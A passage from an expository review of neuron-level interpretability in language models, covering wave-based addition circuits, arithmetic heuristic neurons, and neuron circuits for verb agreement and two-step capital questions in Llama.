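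As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which handles the language tasks but fails most of the reasoning tasks. The separation was weaker and came mainly from the language tasks. This makes it less likely that the tasks alone produce the four groups in the larger models. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair, so there was little successful reasoning for the method to trace.

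The swapping test can miss neurons that the model needs. A language neuron that helps the model read a sum may have the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so swapping the two values changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant to arithmetic. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues did so in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the remaining domains. Zeroing the social-reasoning neurons lowered scores by only 1.5 points on other social-reasoning tasks and 0.6 points on the remaining domains. The language neurons therefore pass a fairly strict test of specificity, but the evidence for a separate group of social-reasoning neurons is much weaker.

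Han and colleagues also zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain while the model answered an open-ended question about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors without its language neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions without its physical-reasoning neurons. We would expect this pattern if the two groups had separate functions, but it comes from a single question.

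## Neurons that add numbers

Ablation can show that a model needs certain neurons for arithmetic, but not how those neurons produce a sum. In a small network trained only to add, researchers have worked out most of the method, which relies on waves. For large language models, one description of what the neurons do is a loose collection of rules of thumb, and the other is a system of waves like the small network's.

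### A clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking.

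The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, it represents the number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

As $a$ goes once around the clock, the angle goes around a circle $k$ times. This network mainly uses five frequencies $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The neurons follow the same frequencies. Nanda and colleagues recorded each neuron on every pair of inputs and found that its activation varies in a regular wave. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, with 44 of them in the group for frequency 14. The output weights of each group also contain only the sine and cosine of that group's frequency, so the groups operate in parallel and their outputs are combined only in the logits.

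### Adding two angles

To add $a$ and $b$ on the clock, the network has to get from the angles $wa$ and $wb$ to the angle $w(a+b)$. A point at angle $\alpha$ on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. A rotation by $\beta$ moves $(1, 0)$ to $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-\sin\beta, \cos\beta)$, so it moves the point to

$$\cos\alpha\,(\cos\beta,\ \sin\beta) + \sin\alpha\,(-\sin\beta,\ \cos\beta)$$

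The rotated point is at angle $\alpha + \beta$, so its coordinates are also the cosine and sine of that angle. With $\alpha = wa$ and $\beta = wb$, this gives the addition formulas:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The formulas require products. A neuron only adds up its weighted inputs, but the nonlinear function it then applies makes products possible. If that function squared its input, two neurons would be enough to multiply $x$ and $y$, because $(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2 = 4xy$. ReLU does not square its input, but its bend also creates product terms, and other neurons in a group can cancel much of the rest. Attention can multiply too, and two of this network's four attention heads already produce products of waves.

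No single neuron has to follow the addition formula, as long as the group does. For frequency 14, the weighted sum that the output layer reads from the neurons is mainly

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The formula requires the two numbers to be equal, and they nearly are. A multiple of $\cos(w(a+b))$ explains 93% of the variation in this sum.

To score a possible answer $c$, the network uses the same kind of formula once more:

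$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This step is easy because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each possible answer $c$, so the network can store them in its output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

### Why one frequency is not enough

If the network used only one frequency, the correct answer would score 1, but two wrong answers would score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. At frequency 1, these are the numbers on either side of the correct answer. At frequency 14, they are the numbers 8 places away, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full circle. Every frequency has two of these wrong answers because 113 is prime. To give the correct answer a lead of 5 logits, the network would have to multiply the scores by more than 3,200, but its training penalised large weights.

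Different frequencies have different rivals, so adding their scores separates the answers. For 100 + 20, with equal weight for all five frequencies, the scores are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
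| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |
| 49 | 0.29 | 0.998 | 0.07 | −0.77 | −0.47 | 0.12 |

The number 15 almost ties with 7 at frequency 14 but scores far lower at frequency 35. The next-highest scores overall belong to 23 and 104, each 16 places from 7, and are 2.41 below the score for 7. Multiplying the scores by about 2 is now enough to give 7 a lead of 5 logits. The frequency groups therefore complement each other, since each rules out answers that another leaves nearly tied with 7.

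Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted waves raised the loss by 3%. The loss was already close to zero, so these percentages are a poor guide to accuracy. In a more telling test, they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the output layer reads from the neurons. The loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

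The waves also explain the delayed jump. They developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers and failed on new sums. The jump came later, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

Some small transformers learn a different method for the same task, called the "Pizza" algorithm. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features that combine by the same trigonometric formulas in a model that generates images of the answers, so these formulas are not limited to transformers that output numbers.

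### Rules of thumb for 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that the models treat as single tokens.

To find the parts involved, they replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from about the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. The researchers then repeated the test on single neurons. For each operator, the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each of these layers, about 1.4% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. On average, the sets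 for any two operators shared roughly 70% of their neurons (an IoU of 54%).

Plotting a neuron's activation against both numbers often revealed a simple pattern. Some neurons fire when one of the numbers is in a certain range, such as 0 to 100. Others fire when the result is in a certain range, or when a number contains a certain digit or leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number. A few fire when the two numbers are equal. The researchers call these patterns heuristics. Neurons that respond to the result often directly raise the logits of matching answers, while those that respond to only one number often provide information for later layers.

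For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. A neuron in layer 16 responds to second numbers that end in 8. No such neuron identifies 158 by itself, but their effects add up in the residual stream. In a simplified version with three made-up neurons, each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule:

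| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 208 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, but 14 other numbers fit two of them. The model needs many more neurons to give 158 most of the probability.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. If a heuristic applied to 1,000 prompts, they took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active and required the two sets to overlap by at least 60%. This threshold is demanding for narrow heuristics, but one such as "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so two unrelated sets would already overlap by 50%. The 91% therefore probably includes some loose matches.

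They tested the heuristics by ablation in two ways. First, they set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. We would expect a partial drop if each answer depends on several heuristics, because the remaining ones still favour the correct number. Second, they ablated the neurons whose heuristics applied to each prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

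The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues thought wrong answers might occur when too few heuristics applied, but prompts with wrong answers had slightly more applicable neurons on average. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was a little lower on the prompts the model got wrong.

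### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found waves in two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They fitted each model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 with a straight line and four circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100$$

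Positions on a circle with period $T$ repeat every $T$ numbers, so the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit and the one with period 2 encodes whether a number is even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers replaced the vector for a number with its fitted helix. The helix restored the answer almost as well as the original vector did.

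Keeping only the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, ranked by a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect, was enough to get 80% of the prompts right. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall as waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, again mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance the model had with the real ones. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly respond to waves in $a$ and $b$ and help build the wave for the sum. Later neurons mainly respond to that wave and raise the logit of the answer.

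Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which waves in $a$ and $b$ become waves in $a+b$. They suspect the model uses the addition formulas, but say Nanda and colleagues had not isolated this step in the small network either.

### How a calendar question led to 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied this step more directly by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model answers by adding ordinary numbers, even though it represents the months as points on a circle. In theory, it could use that circle to move six steps round a clock with 12 hours, much as the small network does with 113.

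They first had to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. For this they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and we want to change only the month to October. The researchers take the model's vector $h_c$ for "six months after October" and use it to change the vector $h_o$ for the April question:

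$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R R^{\top}(h_c - h_o)$$

The columns of $R$ are the chosen directions, and everything perpendicular to them stays unchanged. Training adjusts the directions until the model answers "December", two months after October. The directions then span a causal subspace for the starting month, because changing the vector within it changes the month the model uses.

Just before the MLP of layer 18, the researchers could change the starting month or the number of months to add separately, with success rates above 90%. Just after it, they could no longer do this reliably, but they could change the answer as a whole. They saw the same pattern for weekdays and hours. For plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate even before the layer. The model therefore does an important part of the addition in this MLP.

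The next step was to find the neurons that write the answer. If $d_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$ and $R$ now holds the directions for the answer, the share of the vector's length inside the subspace is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|R^{\top} d_i\|}{\|d_i\|}$$

Feucht and colleagues kept the neurons with a share above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. For plain sums the subspace has 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would typically have a share of about 0.06. The search found 28 neurons for plain sums, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons for the calendar and clock questions were among the 28. Researchers have since recovered these neurons with an attribution method that takes less compute, and in the same work they also found addition and multiplication groups automatically.

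### Six months after August

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector points into the part of the residual stream that holds the circle with the same period. The neurons therefore form groups, as in the small network, but their periods suit base-10 numbers rather than a cycle of 12 months.

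August is month 8, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14. The group with period 2 indicates that the sum is even. The group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 4 when the sum is divided by 5, so the last digit is 4 or 9. Since the sum is even, the last digit must be 4, and the group with period 10 indicates the same digit. The longer periods separate 14 from 4, 24 and 34. Later layers then subtract 12 to convert 14 to month 2, February.

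The neurons don't go through these steps one by one, because all the groups contribute at once. If every period has equal weight and scores a number by the cosine of its distance from 14, the totals are:

| Number | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 15 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
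| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The neurons with the shortest period do the most to separate 14 from 15. When the researchers set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero, probability moved to neighbouring months of the wrong parity.

The last row of the table matches an odd result from Feucht and colleagues, who copied the answer part of the stream from "six months after August" into plain sums. The model then tended to output 14, but 114 also became more likely and was sometimes the most likely output. All six periods divide 100, so these waves have the same values at 14 and 114.

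The model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of such cases, counting both kinds of output, and never gave a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, so it could not yet have reduced the sum to a position on a 12-month circle. In the other direction, copying material from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

The model's errors also suggest that it adds first and then converts the total to a month. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the answer went past December. If the model were moving round a circle, both cases would be equally easy. When it got a question wrong, copying its intermediate result into a plain sum still gave the correct total 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly and failed only at the conversion.

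### Products inside a gated neuron

Llama's gated neurons can multiply two factors directly. On the hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For "six hours after 15:00", both factors are active, and the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

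A remainder of 1 can also arise in other ways, for example from 3 and 3, and other neurons in the group have to handle those cases. Only six neurons have period 5, but they can handle all 25 combinations of two remainders because the addition formulas need just four products of waves for each period. The group's output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct place on the circle, though no single neuron's vector has to point there.

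On plain sums, all 28 neurons use both factors for both numbers, so the division of labour is less clear. The researchers also changed the neurons' activations and measured accuracy, here for steps of at most one full cycle in the calendar and clock tasks:

| Task | Intact | All other neurons in layer 18 set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
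| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

Removing 28 neurons did far more harm than removing the layer's other 14,000 or so. Reversing the signs of those 28 did even more harm than removing them. The wave account predicts this, because reversing a wave's sign shifts it by half a period. The group with period 10 then adds support for a number five away from the correct one, whereas removing the group only takes away its contribution.

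The 28 neurons are not the whole mechanism. All the other layers were intact in these tests, and the model got almost a quarter of plain sums right without the 28. When the 28 were the only active neurons in layer 18, most of the additional errors involved large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods. Sums copied from weekday questions were consistently 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how the model gets from 14 to February.

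### A bag of rules or a system of waves

In both accounts, many neurons each favour a large set of numbers, and the correct answer is the one they favour together. The accounts differ on whether these sets follow a system. If the neurons are a bag of heuristics, their rules can use any range or remainder that happened to help in training. If they form waves, they should have a few fixed periods, and neurons with the same period should work as a group.

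The same neuron can fit both descriptions. A wave with period 10 peaks at one last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would record it as a digit rule. But some of their examples for Llama3-8B fit a wave much better than others:

| Neuron's pattern | Fits a wave with a base-10 period? |
|---|---|
| both numbers leave a remainder of 2 on division by 5 | yes, period 5 |
| the second number ends in 8 | yes, period 10 |
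| raises 63, 163, 263, 363 and similar numbers | yes, period 100 |
| raises 250 to 259 but not 150 to 159 | no |
| fires when the result is a multiple of 8 | no |

The third and fourth neurons are both in the last layer, and someone who looked only at sums between 200 and 300 could describe each as a range rule. Telling a true range from one peak of a wave requires results from a wider span of numbers. The last two rows show that base-10 waves cannot account for every neuron. Nikankin and colleagues similarly call wave features only part of a larger mechanism.

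Their ablations don't show which account is right. A neuron whose rule applies to a prompt is usually active on it, and zeroing an active neuron does more harm than zeroing an inactive one, whether or not the neuron belongs to a wave. The reuse of neurons for months and hours is also weaker evidence for waves than it may seem, because once the model has converted August to 8, any rules about numbers could apply, including irregular ones. Reuse mainly shows that the model does not have a separate adding mechanism for each task.

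The best evidence for waves is that the 28 neurons fall into groups with a few base-10 periods, and each group writes to the circle with the same period as the group. If the neurons followed unrelated rules, there would be no reason to expect this match. Feucht and colleagues also trained linear readouts of the waves only on plain sums, then used them to set the waves in calendar questions to a chosen number. On average, the model's answers moved to the matching month, day or hour. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

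The studies also covered different parts of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues selected thousands of neurons from half of the layers in Llama3-8B by their effect on the answer, while Feucht and colleagues selected 28 from one layer of its successor by where they write their output. Plausibly, waves form the sum around layer 18, and a more mixed set of neurons in later layers turns it into an answer. To test this, researchers could apply both classifications to the same neurons in the same model, using numbers large enough to distinguish a range from a wave.

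## Neurons that work in sequence: verb agreement and a two-step question

When Llama adds two numbers, the neurons of layer 18 all contribute to the sum at once. Other tasks seem to need an intermediate result. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless it has memorised an answer for each city. Arora and colleagues looked for such steps in Llama 3.1 8B by tracing circuits made of single neurons. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Most researchers had built fine-grained circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar dictionaries because they considered neurons too polysemantic.

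### "The parents are", "The parent is"

Arora and colleagues first tested their method on verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and the reverse after "The parent". The benchmark has four sentence templates, and in two of them other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

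The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers hold some of the model's neurons at their average activations and compute two ratios:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

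Here $m(M)$ is the score of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every neuron held at its average. The score $m(C)$ is measured with only the circuit's neurons working normally, and $m(M \setminus C)$ with only the circuit's neurons held at their averages.

Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the model should show none of the behaviour without it.

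Two scores are needed because neurons can be redundant. If either of two neurons is enough to make the model predict "are", a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron is still enough when the first is held at its average.

The tests are lenient because they leave some components outside the circuit working. A neuron that responds equally to singular and plural nouns hardly changes when the researchers hold it at its average, so it keeps working. The circuit therefore contains the neurons that distinguish the two versions of a sentence, but it can omit others that the model needs to process either version. Attention heads also keep working, because these circuits include only MLP neurons as nodes.

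### Measuring before the output projection

Two changes made the neuron circuits small. The first was to measure neurons before the layer's output projection, which multiplies each activation by the neuron's output vector and adds up the results. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of this sum as their "neurons".

Suppose that only one neuron in a layer responds to plural nouns. Keeping its activation preserves everything it contributes. But the projection spreads that contribution over all 4,096 output coordinates, where it mixes with the contributions of some 14,000 other neurons. Keeping one coordinate preserves only a small part of the plural signal, so a circuit needs many coordinates to match one neuron. This explains why circuits built from activations instead of output coordinates were about a hundred times smaller, as described in the first section.

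The change also affected which layers seemed important. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Someone who used only the coordinates might have concluded that the model computes verb agreement almost entirely in those two layers.

### Freezing the nonlinear steps

The second change was to choose neurons with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients. RelP freezes the nonlinear steps when it computes gradients. For example, if a function turned 2 into 1 on a given input, RelP treats it as "multiply by ½".

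This helps with the capped score from the first section, where two activations of 1 add up to 2, the cap reduces the sum to 1, and both gradients are zero. With the factor fixed at ½, each neuron gets an attribution of ½, and the two attributions add up to the score. RelP still can't show that either neuron alone would produce the same score.

Gated neurons need an additional rule because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Llama computes a neuron's activation as $s \cdot g \cdot u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the two weighted sums and $s$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $g$. For $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, $s$ is about 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. If RelP holds $s$ constant and multiplies each gradient by its input, $g$ gets (0.88 × 3) × 2 and $u$ gets (0.88 × 2) × 3, which are both 5.28. Their total would be twice the activation, and it would double again at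 every further gated layer on a path. RelP therefore halves the gradients at each such product.

Freezing also has a cost, which follows from what RelP holds fixed:

| Step | Held fixed | Effects that RelP can miss |
|---|---|---|
| normalisation | the number the model divides by | a neuron that lowers confidence by raising this number |
| attention | how strongly each head attends to each position | a neuron that switches a head on or off |
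| gated neuron | the factor $s$ | a change in how far the gate opens |

GPT-2 has the kinds of neurons listed in the first two rows. RelP would give almost zero attribution to an entropy neuron that acts only through normalisation, because RelP treats the divisor as fixed, and freezing the divisor removed the neuron's effect in the ablation experiments.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement. A circuit of SAE features needs about as many parts. This comparison is fair to the SAEs because Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include an error term, the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP tied with a plain gradient method on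 average, so its advantage may be limited to smaller parts such as neurons.

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they are connected. When the researchers also removed connections, starting from 1,000 neurons with up to 500,000 connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues took the neurons chosen for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" and looked up what makes them fire in ordinary text. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs". Neuron 12056 in layer 19 becomes strongly negative on plural subjects such as "they". Its positive activations are less clear-cut but seem to occur on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Neuron 11158 in layer 30, which has the highest score, is positive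 on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

The neurons' positions suggest a sequence. At "secretaries" and the word after it, the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and carry the noun's number (singular or plural). At "cars", the last word before the verb, most of them are in late layers and carry the verb's number. Attention has to move the information from the earlier words to "cars".

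Neuron 12056 is in the circuit at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position, so the circuit contains fewer different neurons than its count of about 200.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

For the two-step task, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They took the task from an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had used dictionary features instead of neurons. This time they did not use a second sentence for comparison. They measured each neuron's contribution to the five highest logits and kept the neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the total, excluding 12 that are active on every task.

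The Dallas question produced a circuit of 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What one of them responds to or promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | various places in Texas |
| state | 6 | 0 to 21 | statehood |
| capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
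| say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those from the study of Claude, even though the model and the type of part are different. Their layers also roughly follow the order of the reasoning, with Dallas first and Austin last. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and one responds mainly to Houston. They may still be enough for this question, because every city in Texas leads to the same capital.

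To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in one group by a chosen number between −4 and 4 while the model answered. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. So these neurons carry the intermediate result, the state, separately from the requirement to name a capital.

The researchers also varied the strength of neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could change the model's most likely answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such circuits, describes how interrupting the "capital" step in a circuit made of groups of dictionary features also produces "Texas".

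Neither test would be convincing alone. Texas is strongly associated with Dallas, so a damaged model could answer "Texas" even if it never reasons in two steps. But each intervention removes one part, the state or the capital step, and leaves the other intact. If the model had simply memorised that "Dallas" leads to "Austin", there would be no reason to expect this separation. This is a clear example of composition across neurons, because later neurons use the outputs of earlier ones, as the car detector in InceptionV1 uses the outputs of the window and wheel detectors.

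The evidence for the groups is weaker than the evidence for the single neuron. Multiplying by −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which can push the model into states it would never reach by itself. The researchers could also choose the multiplier for each group. A comparison with equally strong changes to random neurons would help. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, perhaps because the group does little here or because some of the other 234 neurons in the circuit compensate for it.

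### Beyond templates and capitals

Four sentence templates and 50 questions with the same wording are a narrow basis for a claim about language models. Real text seldom comes in pairs that differ by one word, so Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test without using pairs to choose the neurons, comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value in the other sentence. Circuits made of neuron activations were again much smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of layer outputs. The method can therefore work without pairs, but the test sentences still came from the same templates.

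The researchers also applied the method to 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution reliably distinguished sums ending in that digit. When they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, they found none that did much better than chance. This agrees with the base-10 periods in the previous section.

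Arora and colleagues asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages and found hundreds of neurons for particular languages and dozens for concepts such as "hot" or temperature. They found no neuron for "opposite" that mattered on every question, whereas the capital neuron was active on every question about capitals. A step of a task can therefore depend heavily on a single neuron, but it does not always do so.

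### Labels for a neuron's role in a task

A second objection concerns the automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues used to pick and group neurons. These came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers every neuron in the model. As with GPT-2 XL, the descriptions are based on text on which a neuron fires strongly, but Choi and colleagues kept the best-scoring of 20 candidates.

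Such a description can be accurate and still miss what the neuron does in a given task. In addition problems, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes almost only when the last digit is 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about presidents and history. Both years end in 7, but someone searching the descriptions for an arithmetic neuron would pass over it. The plural-noun neuron's description, which is about words for "qualities or categories", has a similar problem.

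Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, responded by describing what neurons do within the task. For each neuron, they calculated which words of the prompt made it fire and which possible answers it made more or less likely. They grouped neurons that were similar in both respects, and a language model described each group. A second model predicted the group's inputs and effects from the description, and the description was scored by the correlation between those predictions and the real values.

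On the capitals task, the pipeline recovered a readable circuit without human sorting, although the researchers still chose the number of groups. For eight groups, the automatic descriptions predicted the inputs about as well as human-written labels did, with average scores of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the effects on the answer better, averaging 0.81 against 0.65 for the human labels. Some of that advantage probably arises because the pipeline keeps the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions. Its weakest description, for the inputs of the "say Austin" group, scored 0.44, while the human label scored 0.67.

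*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a similar result for dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B. On 15 circuits that people had already annotated, groups formed by language models were as interpretable as the human groups, or slightly more so. Language models also described the groups for these tests, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would find the groups equally clear.

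### Several circuits for one job

A model may have more than one circuit with perfect scores. Suppose neuron A detects a plural noun, and either of two other neurons, B and B′, can pass the information on. The circuit {A, B} is enough for the task, and the model fails without A and B because B′ has nothing to pass on. The circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, both perfect. The same is true of {A, B′}. A researcher who found only one of these circuits might well describe it as the mechanism for plurals.

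In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something like this in real models. Their main task was copying, where the model should predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They searched for circuits separately with rare tokens, common tokens, two frequency bands in between and a mixed sample. They ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

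The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also produced different circuits that worked equally well. The differences therefore came largely from the search, which has to pick among interchangeable connections. A smaller study of verb agreement found the same pattern.

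To check that their tests could detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts, and the tests detected the difference.

These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the results don't show how much two neuron circuits for the same task would differ. But they suggest some caution about the 200 agreement neurons. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all outgoing connections of the selected parts instead of only the selected connections, a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher. The 200-neuron test also keeps every connection between the selected neurons, so it is good evidence that these neurons are sufficient, but not that the model uses one particular path through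 them. Repeating the search on several samples of sentences would show which neurons are selected consistently.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons make circuits as small as dictionary features do, neurons and dictionary features may be partly the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output using a few active features from a large dictionary, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it receives.

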